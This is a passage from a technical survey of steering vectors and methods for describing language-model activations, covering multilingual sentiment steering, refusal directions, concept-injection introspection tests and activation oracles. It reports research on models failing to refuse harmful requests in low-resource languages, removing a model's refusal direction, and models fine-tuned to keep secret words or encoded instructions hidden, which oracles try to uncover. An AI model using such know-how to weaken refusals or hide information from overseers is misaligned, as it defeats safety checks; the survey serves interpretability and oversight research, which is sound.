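The pooled vector was better in 16 of the 33 combinations. Only two of these involved the first four languages in the table, which have the most training data. For the next four, from Indonesian to Basque, pooling raised the average by 1.4 to 2.5 points, a significant gain in each model. For the last three, only Gemma had a significant gain (2.0 points). These effects are small compared with the differences between models. For example, Hausa text follows the intended sentiment more than half the time in Gemma and almost never in Qwen.

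The largest loss from pooling was in Chinese text from Qwen, where success fell from 53.4% to 48.0%. Laurent and colleagues suggest that Qwen has specialised in Chinese and that pooling dilutes its sharp Chinese representations. But the better vector came from English words. The researchers never steered with a vector from Chinese words alone, so their results can't show whether Qwen has a separate sentiment direction for Chinese that pooling dilutes.

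The design also doesn't show whether pooling languages helps with Hausa. The pool contains Hausa words and the English list does not, so a vector from the Hausa list alone might have done just as well. The tests by Liu and colleagues avoid this problem because they always leave the target language out of the average.

### Whether a shorter English vector would do as well

In tuning tests, the English vector often reduced text in other languages to repeated fragments when its strength approached 1.0. The pooled vector was generally more stable. Laurent and colleagues attribute this difference to the vectors' lengths. In Gemma, the English vector is very long, the pooled vector has a length of about 5,000, and a vector made from Javanese words alone has a length of only about 2,000.

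At a strength of 1, the pooled vector therefore moves a Javanese activation 2.5 times the distance between the average negative and average positive Javanese words, and the English vector moves it further. These lengths are for the complete vectors. The experimenters changed only some of the coordinates, which make up a much shorter vector with a peak length of around 500 in Gemma.

The pooled vector must be shorter than the English one mainly because it averages long vectors with short ones. Cancellation between languages explains little of the difference. The English and Javanese vectors are closely aligned, with a cosine of 0.91 in Qwen and higher in the other two models. If eleven equally long vectors all had a cosine of 0.91 with one another, their average would be only 4% shorter than each of them.

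If length were the only problem, lowering the strength of the English vector could solve it. Laurent and colleagues tried strengths of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 and chose 0.5 for the English vector in all three models. Since 0.5 was the lowest strength they tried, a lower one might have worked better, at least in some languages.

They did test the idea directly for Hausa in Gemma by shrinking the English vector to the length of the pooled one and applying both at the same strength:

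| Vector | Layers and coordinates chosen for | Right sentiment (%) | Right sentiment and language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, original length | English vector | 60.8 | 54.6 |
| English, rescaled | English vector | 61.3 | 56.1 |
| English, rescaled | Pooled vector | 61.4 | 56.5 |
| Pooled | Pooled vector | 64.4 | 58.9 |

Shortening the English vector closed 1.5 to 1.9 points of the 4.3-point gap between it and the pooled vector. The remaining gap is statistically significant when only sentiment is scored, but not for the success rate, which also requires the right language. A shorter English vector therefore probably does not work quite as well as the pooled one. However, the evidence comes from one language in one model, and nobody searched for the best length.

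The figurative-language experiments offer some independent support, because all the vectors there had the same length. The pooled vector's advantage over a typical single vector must therefore have come from its direction. So pooling can improve a vector's direction as well as its length, but a fair comparison has to tune the strength separately for each vector and each language.

### Refusal directions

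Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests using mostly English examples, and the models often refuse less reliably in other languages. Subtracting a model's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean activation on harmful ones gives a direction that influences whether the model refuses. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reported that such a direction transfers between languages in which the model already refuses reliably.

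Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, later found limits when testing Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one Qwen model. The English direction restored refusals almost completely in Belarusian but only partly in Bashkir and Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik had no reliable effect in any language, including their own.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found evidence that models can fail to refuse harmful requests in languages with little training data even when they recognise the harm. They pooled activations from ten languages with plenty of training data into one harmfulness direction. This direction still separated harmful from harmless requests in languages with little data, including in many cases where the model failed to refuse. In two of three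 models it also influenced refusals more than the English direction did, and in the third the two were about equal.

Harmful requests in the low-resource languages scored lower along this direction, so their activations were less likely to reach the range where the model refuses. In Qwen2.5 7B, Aziz and colleagues therefore had to steer more strongly to restore refusals in these languages than in high-resource ones. If steering overwhelms text in languages like Javanese, as the earlier explanation holds, we would expect them to need weaker steering.

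The two findings are compatible if different things limit success in each test. The model refuses only when the activation passes some threshold, so a request that starts further below it needs a larger push. The sentiment test also required the model to keep writing Javanese, and a large push can stop it from doing so. So there is no general rule that languages with little data need gentler steering. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language to decide when to intervene, which increased refusals of harmful requests without a similar increase for harmless ones.

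English data alone may sometimes be enough to steer a model in other languages. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) used only English activations to strengthen refusals in Hausa, Igala, Igbo and Yoruba, though the transfer failed under conditions that could be identified beforehand. But *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that requests in low-resource languages are only weakly connected to the model's English representation of harm. This evidence is correlational, and a direction may still separate two kinds of request in a language whose activations lie far from the English ones.

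*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that the direction for a model's default assistant character differs between languages.

Ivanova's result means that adding more languages to a pooled vector can make it worse. In an equally weighted average, a Bashkir vector with little usable signal reduces the weight of the vectors that work. It is better to test each source vector before adding it to the pool than to exclude languages whose text steers poorly, because Bengali supplied effective metaphor vectors for other languages even though Bengali text barely responded to steering.

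### When the language is the target

Experimenters sometimes want to change how a model handles a language rather than what the text expresses. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) gave models six worked examples in English followed by a question in another language. To make a language vector for German, for instance, they ran translated pairs of texts through the model and subtracted the average activation on the English versions from the average on the German versions. They added this vector to activations in the prompt, hoping to bring the English examples closer to the German question.

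They also tried replacing each language's vector with that of its nearest or farthest language, measured by the angle between the vectors, or with a random vector. All the replacements had the same length as the original. These are the average scores of Llama 3.1 8B on MGSM, a test of school mathematics, in twelve languages:

| Condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| English examples, no steering | 61.01 |
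| Vector of the farthest language | 62.10 |
| Random vector | 62.43 |
| Vector of the nearest language | 63.59 |
| The language's own vector | 65.87 |
| Examples written in the target language | 68.16 |

Even random vectors helped slightly, because the experimenters searched for the best layer, strength and position for every vector, which can find a useful setting by luck. The gain from the language's own vector was 3.4 points larger.

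The test had only 84 questions per language, about 1,000 in all. Each language's own vector beat the nearest language's vector by 23 questions in total, but the random and farthest-language vectors differed by only about three, too few to rank them. Much of the gain also depends on tuning, since the languages' own vectors reached only 63.00% with one setting for all languages.

Pooling is the wrong tool here because it removes the part that the experimenter wants. In the additive form, the content of the translated texts cancels, and the vector for language i is ℓ_i − ℓ_English. Averaging over k languages gives

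(1/k) Σ ℓ_i − ℓ_English

With twelve languages, the pooled vector contains only a twelfth of the German part, but the English part is still subtracted in full. Adding this vector would move an activation away from English without moving it towards any particular language.

Kirtane and Huang did not test a pooled vector, but their result for the farthest language suggests that pooling would achieve little. The farthest language's vector also contains the full step away from English, yet it did no better than a random vector. Pooling might still be useful among closely related languages. The Catalan vector raised accuracy in Galician from 64.3% to 71.4%, compared with 73.8% for the Galician vector. An average over a few related languages could therefore work for a language that has no translated texts.

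## Descriptions from models not trained to read vectors

Translating a vector takes only enough information to choose one word. To learn more about what their averaged vectors contained, Dumas and colleagues had the model write a dictionary definition from each one. They took the idea from definition modelling, which Noraset and colleagues introduced in 2017 to test word vectors. If a system can write a good definition from a vector, the vector must capture much of the word's meaning. Dumas and colleagues did no training for the task and instead patched the vectors into the language model itself.

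### Defining an averaged vector

The prompt is a short dictionary. It gives several words with their definitions, such as "apple" and "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and ends with a word left undefined, such as "ant". The experimenters took several source prompts containing the word for another concept, such as "book", recorded the activations at that word's last token, and averaged them across prompts at each layer. They then replaced the activations at the last token of "ant" with these averages at every layer and let the model write the definition.

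Some averages came from translation prompts and others from dictionary prompts in other languages. The concepts were the same 200 picturable words as in the translation experiments, and BabelNet supplied the reference definitions. Dumas and colleagues scored four other texts for comparison:

| Comparison | Text |
|---|---|
| BabelNet | One reference definition of "book", chosen at random |
| Ordinary prompt | The model's definition when the prompt ends with "book" |
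| Foreign word | The model's definition when the prompt ends with the word for book in one of the source languages |
| Repeated word | The word "book" alone |

A separate model turned each text into an embedding, a vector that represents the meaning of the whole text. The score of a definition d is its similarity to the average embedding of the concept's n reference definitions:

score(d) = sim( e(d), (1/n) Σ e(g_m) )

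For the BabelNet comparison, the average leaves out the definition under test.

In English, Chinese and French, definitions written from averaged vectors scored about as well as those from the ordinary prompt, or better. Averaging over several languages helped slightly. Whether the averages came from translation or dictionary prompts made little difference, and the pattern was similar in Aya 23 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

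The English test is the cleanest because none of its source words were English. Some of the translation prompts used for the Chinese test started from a Chinese word. The translation prompts used for the French test all started from an English word, so their average covers several output languages but only one input language. The averages from dictionary prompts have neither problem and did about as well, so the overlap in languages probably doesn't explain the result.

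The score measures whether a definition is about the right thing, but it is a poor test of accuracy. A definition that called a lemon a sweet red citrus fruit would probably still be close to the reference definitions. The score also can't show whether the details in a definition came from the vector. Once the vector has led the model to the concept "book", the model can add pages and covers from its general knowledge, as it does for the ordinary prompt. The experiment does show that an averaged vector identifies its concept well enough to keep a sentence on topic.

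### Patchscopes and SelfIE

The definition experiment is one case of a general technique. *Patchscopes* (2024) describes each case by its source and its target. The source is a prompt S, token position i, model M and layer l, and the target is a prompt T, position i\*, model M\* and layer l\*. The source activation replaces the target one, as in ordinary patching, but the two layers and even the two models may differ. The framework also covers older methods such as the logit lens, which is equivalent to writing a middle-layer activation into the last layer and reading off the next token.

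To get a description in words, researchers use a target prompt that contains a placeholder for the vector and a request. One *Patchscopes* prompt is "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", with the vector written over its last token. SelfIE, which Chen, Vondrick and Mao published in the same year, writes the vector over blank tokens and starts the model's answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I'll summarize your message". Another kind of prompt repeats each item, as in "king king", so the model should repeat whatever the vector represents. With this prompt, Dumas and colleagues could decode the concept of a translation prompt from layer 16 onwards, which agrees with their main patching experiment.

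The layer a vector comes from has to suit the layer where it is inserted. If the experimenter inserts a vector from layer 25 at layer 2, the next 23 layers process it again, although they normally receive something much closer to the original tokens. If the vector goes in at layer 25, the rest of the prompt has already picked up information from the placeholder, and few layers remain to turn the vector into an answer. Dumas and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing the placeholder's activation at every layer with an average from the same layer. That isn't possible for a steering vector that exists at only one layer.

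The vector's length matters because later layers add their outputs to it. Suppose they add a total of length 10 at right angles to the inserted vector. A vector of length 40 still has a cosine of 0.97 with the sum, but one of length 5 has a cosine of only 0.45. Activations usually grow longer from layer to layer, so a vector from an early layer may be too short for a late one. A difference in means has another disadvantage, because the subtraction removes the offset that every ordinary activation contains.

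Even with suitable layers and lengths, the description may come from the prompt and the model's usual phrasing rather than from the vector. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites a 2026 finding that familiar word associations can override the information in the vector. A fluent, plausible description is therefore weak evidence that the vector contained what the description mentions.

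### Concepts several tokens long

Gong and colleagues therefore separated the proposal of a description from the test of whether it fits the vector. Their method, Concept Lens, builds on the J-lens, a 2026 relative of the logit lens. The J-lens uses a matrix J_l, which estimates how a small change to an activation at layer l alters the final-layer vectors at the same and later positions, on average over many texts. It then ranks tokens by

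softmax( W_U N(J_l h) )

where N is the model's final rescaling step. The result is still a list of single tokens. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to complete a sentence whose answer was "event horizon". At layer 24, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth, which could point to a black hole or to black coffee. Averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" would not settle the matter, because "hole black" has the same average.

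Concept Lens first takes tokens from the ranked list as possible first words and has the model complete each one with the original text in view. It then builds a vector for each candidate. To do this, it puts the candidate in a fixed prompt, followed by the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and records the activations on that sentence. It subtracts their usual values and averages the differences with fixed weights. The result should mostly reflect the candidate, since nothing else in the prompt varies.

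The candidate's vector and the original activation often come from different layers. To compare them, the method looks for a vector at the original layer whose estimated effect on the final layer matches that of the candidate's vector. It compares only directions, because the averaging and the matching don't preserve a meaningful length.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 sentences that depend on an unstated concept, using five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The right concept reached the top ten at some middle layer for 36.6% of sentences. The figure was 54.5% with a different underlying lens and 21.7% for an older method with a fixed list of concepts. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80.2–98.8% of sentences, depending on the model and lens. Most failures therefore happen because the right concept is missing from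 the candidates, and the scoring works well when it is included.

The model has the original text when it proposes candidates, so it can guess many of them without the vector. Given the text and the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly in 89.9% of cases. Evidence that the activation contributes something therefore has to come from the scoring and from a replacement test. In that test, Gong and colleagues replaced one concept's vector with another's during a run, and the models' answers shifted towards those that fit the replacement.

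The method can also reveal differences that don't appear in the model's answer. In one example, a model answered that Noor is the youngest in two puzzles, though one of them contained a contradiction. The readout was "contradiction between the statements" for that puzzle and "youngest person" for the consistent one.

A description can also come from a store of existing text. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran about three million image captions through a language model and saved the activations at every token. To describe a new vector, the method finds the saved activations with the highest cosine similarity to it and returns the words and captions they came from. They used it on models that take pictures as well as text. For a patch of a picture showing a building, the nearest word was "stories", in a caption about a building with many stories.

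Across 15 such models, the method gave a recognisable description for 68% of image patches, against 24% for the logit lens and 32% for comparison with the model's input vectors for single tokens. GPT-5 judged the descriptions, and its judgements agreed substantially with human labels. The standard was generous, since only one of the five nearest words had to match, and it could match a related idea or something elsewhere in the picture.

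The same experiments show why it is not always safe to patch a vector into the layer with the same number. Image patches at the input and in early layers were more similar to text activations from middle layers, such as 8 to 16, than to those from their own layer. Searching existing text also prevents the model from inventing a fluent description. But every vector has a nearest neighbour, so the method returns a caption even for a vector with no meaning. It can't return a concept that is missing from the captions.

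### Reports on an injected vector

In all these methods, the experimenter supplies a vector and uses a prompt that presupposes there is something to describe. The vector comes from a different run than the one that produces the description, and perhaps from a different model. In concept injection, the experimenter instead adds a vector to a model's activations while the model answers a question about its own state. The model has to report whether anything is there before it can say what it is, and it could do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other.

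Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran this test on nine of Anthropic's Claude models, of which Opus 4 and 4.1 were then the most capable. To make a concept vector, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, and recorded the activation just before the answer. The vector for word w is that activation minus the average over 100 other words:

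v_w = a(w) − (1/100) Σ a(u)

Like mean-centring, the subtraction removes the offset and everything else that the requests share.

The choice of those 100 words still affects the vector, as the post *Who else is steering* points out. Using a different set changes every concept vector by the same amount, the difference between the two sets' averages. A model that reacted to this shared part would seem to detect many different concepts.

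The model reads in the prompt that on half the trials a researcher will have injected a "thought" into its network. It is then asked whether it detects one and what it is about. The injection begins just before the question and continues throughout the answer. An answer counts as a success if it is coherent and the model says yes before mentioning the concept and names the concept correctly. The yes must come first because steering could make a model start talking about bread, and the model could then work out from its own words that something was wrong.

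Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Each combination had only 50 trials, so this is about ten successes, and choosing the best combination afterwards probably inflates the rate slightly. Success peaked sharply at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. At later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injection, or reported it only after using the word.

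Lindsey tried injection strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and found that 2 and 4 worked best. The model usually didn't report weaker injections, and with stronger ones the concept dominated its answer. For example, when the concept was dust, the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best.

Several controls address false alarms:

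- Without an injection, none of the standard models said yes in 100 trials. A true rate of up to about 3% would still be compatible with this.
- Injecting the same vectors during 20 unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often.
- Saying yes might simply have been the easiest way to bring up the injected word. Lindsey therefore invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and the success rate stayed at about the same level (18% of 50 trials).
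- Random vectors led to a reported injection in 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8.

Matching random vectors by length is a weaker control than it seems. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that two disturbances of equal size can damage the model's processing by different amounts.

The results also depend on the long explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had identified the concept.

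In another experiment, Lindsey did not mention injection to the model. He put the word "bread" into the model's previous answer, where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident. When he also injected the vector for bread at an earlier point in the conversation, the model accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model compares its words with earlier activations, at least in this situation. The best layer for injection differed from the one in the main test, so the two tests may involve separate mechanisms.

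### Detection without identification

The basic effect also appears in open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two of the largest open models with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, tested Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts.

| Model | Reports an injection (%) | Also names the concept (%) | False alarms |
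|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20 | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3 235B, best layers | 53.9 | 13.9 | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7 | 12.9 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8 | 4.6 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without its refusal direction | 63.8 | 24.1 | 7.3% |

The figures for Qwen and Llama leave out incoherent answers, which were common under strong steering. In Qwen, layer 30 was best for reporting an injection and layer 70 for naming the concept. The last row suggests that safety training makes models report injections less often, perhaps because it teaches them to deny having thoughts.

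Models report an injection far more often than they correctly name the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance without access to its content and then make up an answer. Their grading may exaggerate this pattern, because they told the grading model to be very lenient, so some near misses probably counted as correct and were left out of the wrong guesses. But lenient grading can't explain why Qwen wrongly guessed "apple" thousands of times.

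Detection and naming also respond differently to changes in the experiment. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced "Ok" in the model's earlier reply with the concept word, correct naming in Qwen rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4, without any false alarms. When they instead stopped the injection before the model began to answer, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often if the injection was at layer 50 or later. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, and correct ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

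Even detection depends on the question in ways that are hard to reconcile with self-knowledge. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say yes when asked whether another model had received an injection. Lederman and Mahowald then focused on layers where this did not happen. Even there, at layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials. In 16.3%, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen still said yes more often to questions about its own injected thoughts than to any of these, so some of the effect remains, though less than the raw detection rates suggest.

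### Whether the vector names itself

When the injection continues during the answer, it makes the word for the injected concept more likely at every token. A model that has written "the injected thought is about" may then write "oceans" for the same reason that any model steered toward oceans talks about them. The post *Introspection or entropy?* calls this concept leakage. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* accepts much of this point. It describes correct naming as unsurprising and concentrates on detection instead.

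Leakage is one case of causal bypassing, the subject of another post, *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. According to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), bypassing occurs when an intervention causes an accurate-looking report without acting through the internal state being reported.

*Introspection or entropy?* also offers an explanation for the yes answers. Across 14 open models, injection moved the scores for "yes" and "no" closer together on all kinds of questions, including whether the Earth is flat. Counting answers can hide this shift. Suppose the score for "yes" is 10 below that for "no" on the flat-Earth question and 2 below it on the injection question. If injection raises "yes" by 6 relative to "no" on both questions, the probability of "yes" (relative to "no") stays below 2% for the flat Earth but rises from 12% to 98% for the injected thought.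 Unrelated questions with obvious answers are therefore a weak control if experimenters only count yes answers.

In the post, the shift on the injection question minus the shift on factual questions averaged close to zero across models (+0.013). But individual models showed large effects in both directions, from +4.14 in one small Qwen model to −2.83 in a larger one, so the average doesn't show that every model lacks the ability.

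In another test, the prompt named a concept and the experimenter injected either that concept or a very different one. If the models had access to the injected content, they should have said yes more readily when the named and injected concepts matched. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference, which is consistent with the many wrong guesses of "apple".

A loss of confidence can't fully explain detection. It moves the scores for "yes" and "no" closer together, which makes the two answers equally likely at most, so a model that samples its answers should say yes no more than half the time. But about half of the 500 concepts in Gemma were detected 66% of the time on average. The Gemma experimenters also ruled out a simple push towards "yes". They took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between the two vectors, then its exact opposite. If a single direction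 produced the yes answers, at most one of the two injections could produce them, but both did in 23.3% of pairs. General confusion, however, could produce yes answers in both directions.

The best answer to the leakage objection is to remove the vector before asking about it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first turn of a conversation with fixed wording, then asked about the injection in the second turn. Models store some intermediate results for earlier tokens so that later tokens can use them, and the injection could affect the second turn only through these stored results.

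With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, an injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. The logit lens showed a strong "yes" around layers 58 to 62 that mostly faded in the last two or three layers, so ordinary testing could easily miss the signal.

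Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and measured how much information its choice gave about the injected one. The measure is 0 bits if the choice is unrelated to the injected concept and log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits if the model always identifies it. The explanatory document raised the result from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best of 24 prompts raised it to 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the model assigned 99.9% probability to programming when it was the injected concept, but it never identified cats or bread.

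These findings show that information about the concept survives after the steering stops. But Lederman and Mahowald object that the stored results may only make the concept's word more likely in the second turn, which could easily affect a choice from a list. The test rules out leakage from a vector that is still active, but not from the stored results.

The prompt also affected the results in puzzling ways. In Qwen, a vague question preceded by meaningless filler text gave the highest accuracy, 84%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Answers to questions that the model often gets wrong anyway, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points towards "yes". Because the effect depends so much on wording, it is difficult to describe as a stable ability.

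### An injection or just something unusual

Even if models can detect a disturbance, they may be unable to tell that it was in their activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the activations were unchanged but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which both passed the original test, often reported injected thoughts in these trials too.

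That mistake is understandable when the model can only choose between an injection and nothing, since the prompt does change the model's state. So Singh and colleagues added a third option, manipulation through the text. Llama then performed close to chance and mostly chose the injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Similarly, the model in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment did about equally well when the prompt wrongly stated that researchers had retrained its weights.

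Singh and colleagues argue that detecting injections accurately isn't enough to show that a model monitors itself. A simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain length would detect many injections, yet nobody would say that it monitors its own thoughts. They also concede that failing to detect injections wouldn't rule out self-monitoring, since a model could represent its own state correctly without any information about what caused it. Their experiment shows that the usual test doesn't establish self-monitoring, but it leaves open whether models have any.

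*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced Gemma's detection of injected vectors to two groups of features, a more complex mechanism than a simple threshold. The first group, soon after the injection layer, responds to disturbances in many directions and suppresses the second, which otherwise makes the model answer no. Naming the concept depends mostly on other features, in later layers.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found a small circuit of attention heads in three model families. The unmodified base model lacks this circuit and reports injections about 40% of the time, whether or not a vector was injected. In OLMo 3.1 32B, reliable detection first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. These results are consistent with the models having a detector of unusual states, though a fairly elaborate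 one.

Results from models that process pictures are another reason to distinguish between detecting an injected concept, identifying it and identifying its source. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injected a concept while the model processed a picture, and added a second vector that makes reports of an injection more likely. With an introduction adapted from Lindsey's, the model reported an injection in 39% of trials but correctly reported the concept as a thought in only 2.7%. In 49%, it listed the concept among the things it could see in the picture.

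## Models trained to answer questions about vectors

Models that haven't been trained to describe vectors do it badly, partly because ordinary training never rewards a correct description of an activation. Fine-tuning could teach them, but it needs thousands of activations paired with correct answers, and nobody can look up what an activation means. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) got around this by controlling what the model had been told.

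### Questions about a known instruction

Their method gives a model an instruction, records its activations, and trains a second copy of the model, called the decoder, to answer questions about the instruction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reproduce one of the training examples:

1. A user tells the model to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response, and the model agrees.
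2. The user asks whether there is any thought-provoking idea it would like to discuss.
3. The experimenter records activations from this conversation.
4. The decoder receives the activations in place of some of its input tokens, followed by the question "In what ways does the assistant engage the user through its responses?"
5. Training makes the stored answer more probable. Here the answer is that the assistant presents logical paradoxes involving quantum mechanics, which spark curiosity.

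The activations can come from the instruction alone, the later message alone, or the later message and the model's reply. The later message is the more interesting source because it doesn't mention physics, so any information about the instruction in its activations must have arrived through attention.

The stored answers describe what the experimenter told the model, which may differ from what the model took in. They would be the same even if the instruction had had no effect on the model. The example also shows that a decoder could learn to give vague answers, since "sparking curiosity" would fit almost any lively conversation.

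### Steering with a question and an answer

Researchers can also use the decoder to steer. The experimenter picks a question and the answer that should become true, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and "Formal and professional". The decoder's loss for an activation h is

L(h) = −log P(answer | question, h)

and the gradient of this loss shows how to change h so that the answer becomes more likely:

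h̃ = h − η ∇L(h)

where η is the size of the step. Pan and colleagues used this loss to make models less biased on pairs of stereotyped sentences and to control the sentiment of their text. Unlike a difference in means, the method needs no new set of contrasting examples for each property, and the push can vary from one activation to the next. But the gradient may find a change that alters the decoder's answer without altering the model's behaviour, so the steered text has to be the test of success.

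### Activation oracles

Early decoders answered narrow sets of questions, and researchers tested them on material much like their training data. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders for general use and tested them on tasks quite different from those in training. The input to an activation oracle contains a layer number, one placeholder token (a question mark) for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

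After the oracle's second layer, the experimenters add each vector v to the activation h at its placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The added vector always has the same length as the existing activation, so vectors from early and late layers need no separate adjustment. Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's activation. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the activations at the placeholders grew during training, by a factor of 20 when they injected vectors after the first layer and by a factor of 100,000 after the second. Adding a vector of matched length fixed this. Replacement can still work with a different set-up, since the oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 used it at the first layer with a constant scale.

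The training data contains about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby text | 600,000 | Predict tokens just before or after the activations |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes or no, for example on sentiment, tense or truth |
| System prompts | 64,000 | Answer the questions of Pan and colleagues about an instruction |

The nearby-text task needs no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like. In the classification task, two thirds of the examples supply a single activation from near the end of the text, because an oracle given activations for every token could often reconstruct the text and classify that instead (text inversion). The position varies because oracles trained on one fixed position generalised poorly. All activations come from layers a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through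 the model. With low-rank adaptation, training an oracle for Qwen3 8B took ten hours on one H100 graphics processor.

### Secrets and invented people

The main tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to learn information without revealing it. In one set of 20 Gemma 2 9B models, each model played a word game in which it gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never output the word. The experimenters demanded the word, recorded the model's activations during its harmless reply, and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was trained only on the original Gemma, so it could not have learned the secret words from its own fine-tuning.

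In a second test, Llama 3.3 70B followed an extra instruction that it received in encoded form and had learned not to reveal. A third test used models that had learned facts about 100 invented people, such as a favourite food or board game. The prompt contained only a person's name, and the oracle had to supply the fact.

| Test | Oracle (%) | Comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word, Gemma | 21 | 4 (best earlier interpretability method) |
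| Encoded instruction, Llama | 59 | 52 (best earlier interpretability method) |
| Invented people, open models | about 14 | about 5 (untrained verbaliser) |
| Invented people, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35 | – |

The oracle recovers some information that never appears in the prompt, using one question instead of a pipeline built for each task. But it still gives the wrong word in about four out of five cases. For the secret word, activations from the single token that opens the assistant's turn worked better than activations from the whole sequence, which were used for the main result.

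Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping task and reported results for the one that did better on separate validation prompts. They also compared the oracle with methods that use only a model's text. The best of these made the model continue a user message beginning "The secret is...". The oracle matched or beat it on two of the three secret-keeping tasks, but not on the third, which concerned the user's gender.

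The low scores for invented people may partly reflect weak knowledge in the fine-tuned models. These models answered more than 80% of open questions correctly but scored close to chance when the same questions required a yes or no answer. In a related dataset, even linear probes reached only 25%. Claude's higher score is hard to interpret because its oracle differed from the others in several ways, including full retraining instead of low-rank adaptation.

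### More varied training

Karvonen and colleagues built up the training mixture one kind of data at a time. The full mixture gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Because each addition increased both the variety and the amount of data, they also trained two oracles for Qwen3 8B on 400,000 examples each. One used only system-prompt questions and classification, while the other used nearby text for 60% of its examples. The second did better on most measures, although it was trained on far fewer questions and answers. Increasing the mixture to a million examples improved results further, so variety and quantity both seem to matter.

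An oracle trained only on Pan and colleagues' questions was already about as good as the earlier interpretability methods on all three secret-keeping tasks, but it was more sensitive to the learning rate than the oracle trained on the full mixture. On the user's gender, it scored 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best. The accuracy of the oracle trained on the full mixture changed little across most learning rates.

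Some later oracles are built differently. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes one for Qwen3.6 27B that takes activations from every layer and inserts each at the corresponding layer of the oracle. This removes the mismatch between layers that causes problems for untrained verbalisers. In three eighths of the training data, the oracle predicts nearby text, and in another three eighths it answers questions about the user. In the remaining quarter, it predicts the model's responses or the next step in its reasoning, which should reward attention to what the model is about to do.

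### Answers from a short list of concepts

An activation oracle gives an answer but no record of how the activation led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, put a narrow passage between the activation and the verbaliser. A part called the encoder compares each activation a with a large dictionary of learned directions and keeps only the strongest matches:

a′ = W_emb TopK( W_enc a + b )

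The matrix W_enc and the vector b give every concept a score, TopK sets all but the k highest scores to zero, and W_emb turns the remaining scores back into a vector, a′. For Llama 3.1 8B, the dictionary has 32,768 concepts and k is 16. The decoder receives a′ and a question, but not the original activation. Because the encoder does not receive the question, it has to pass on concepts that are useful for many possible questions.

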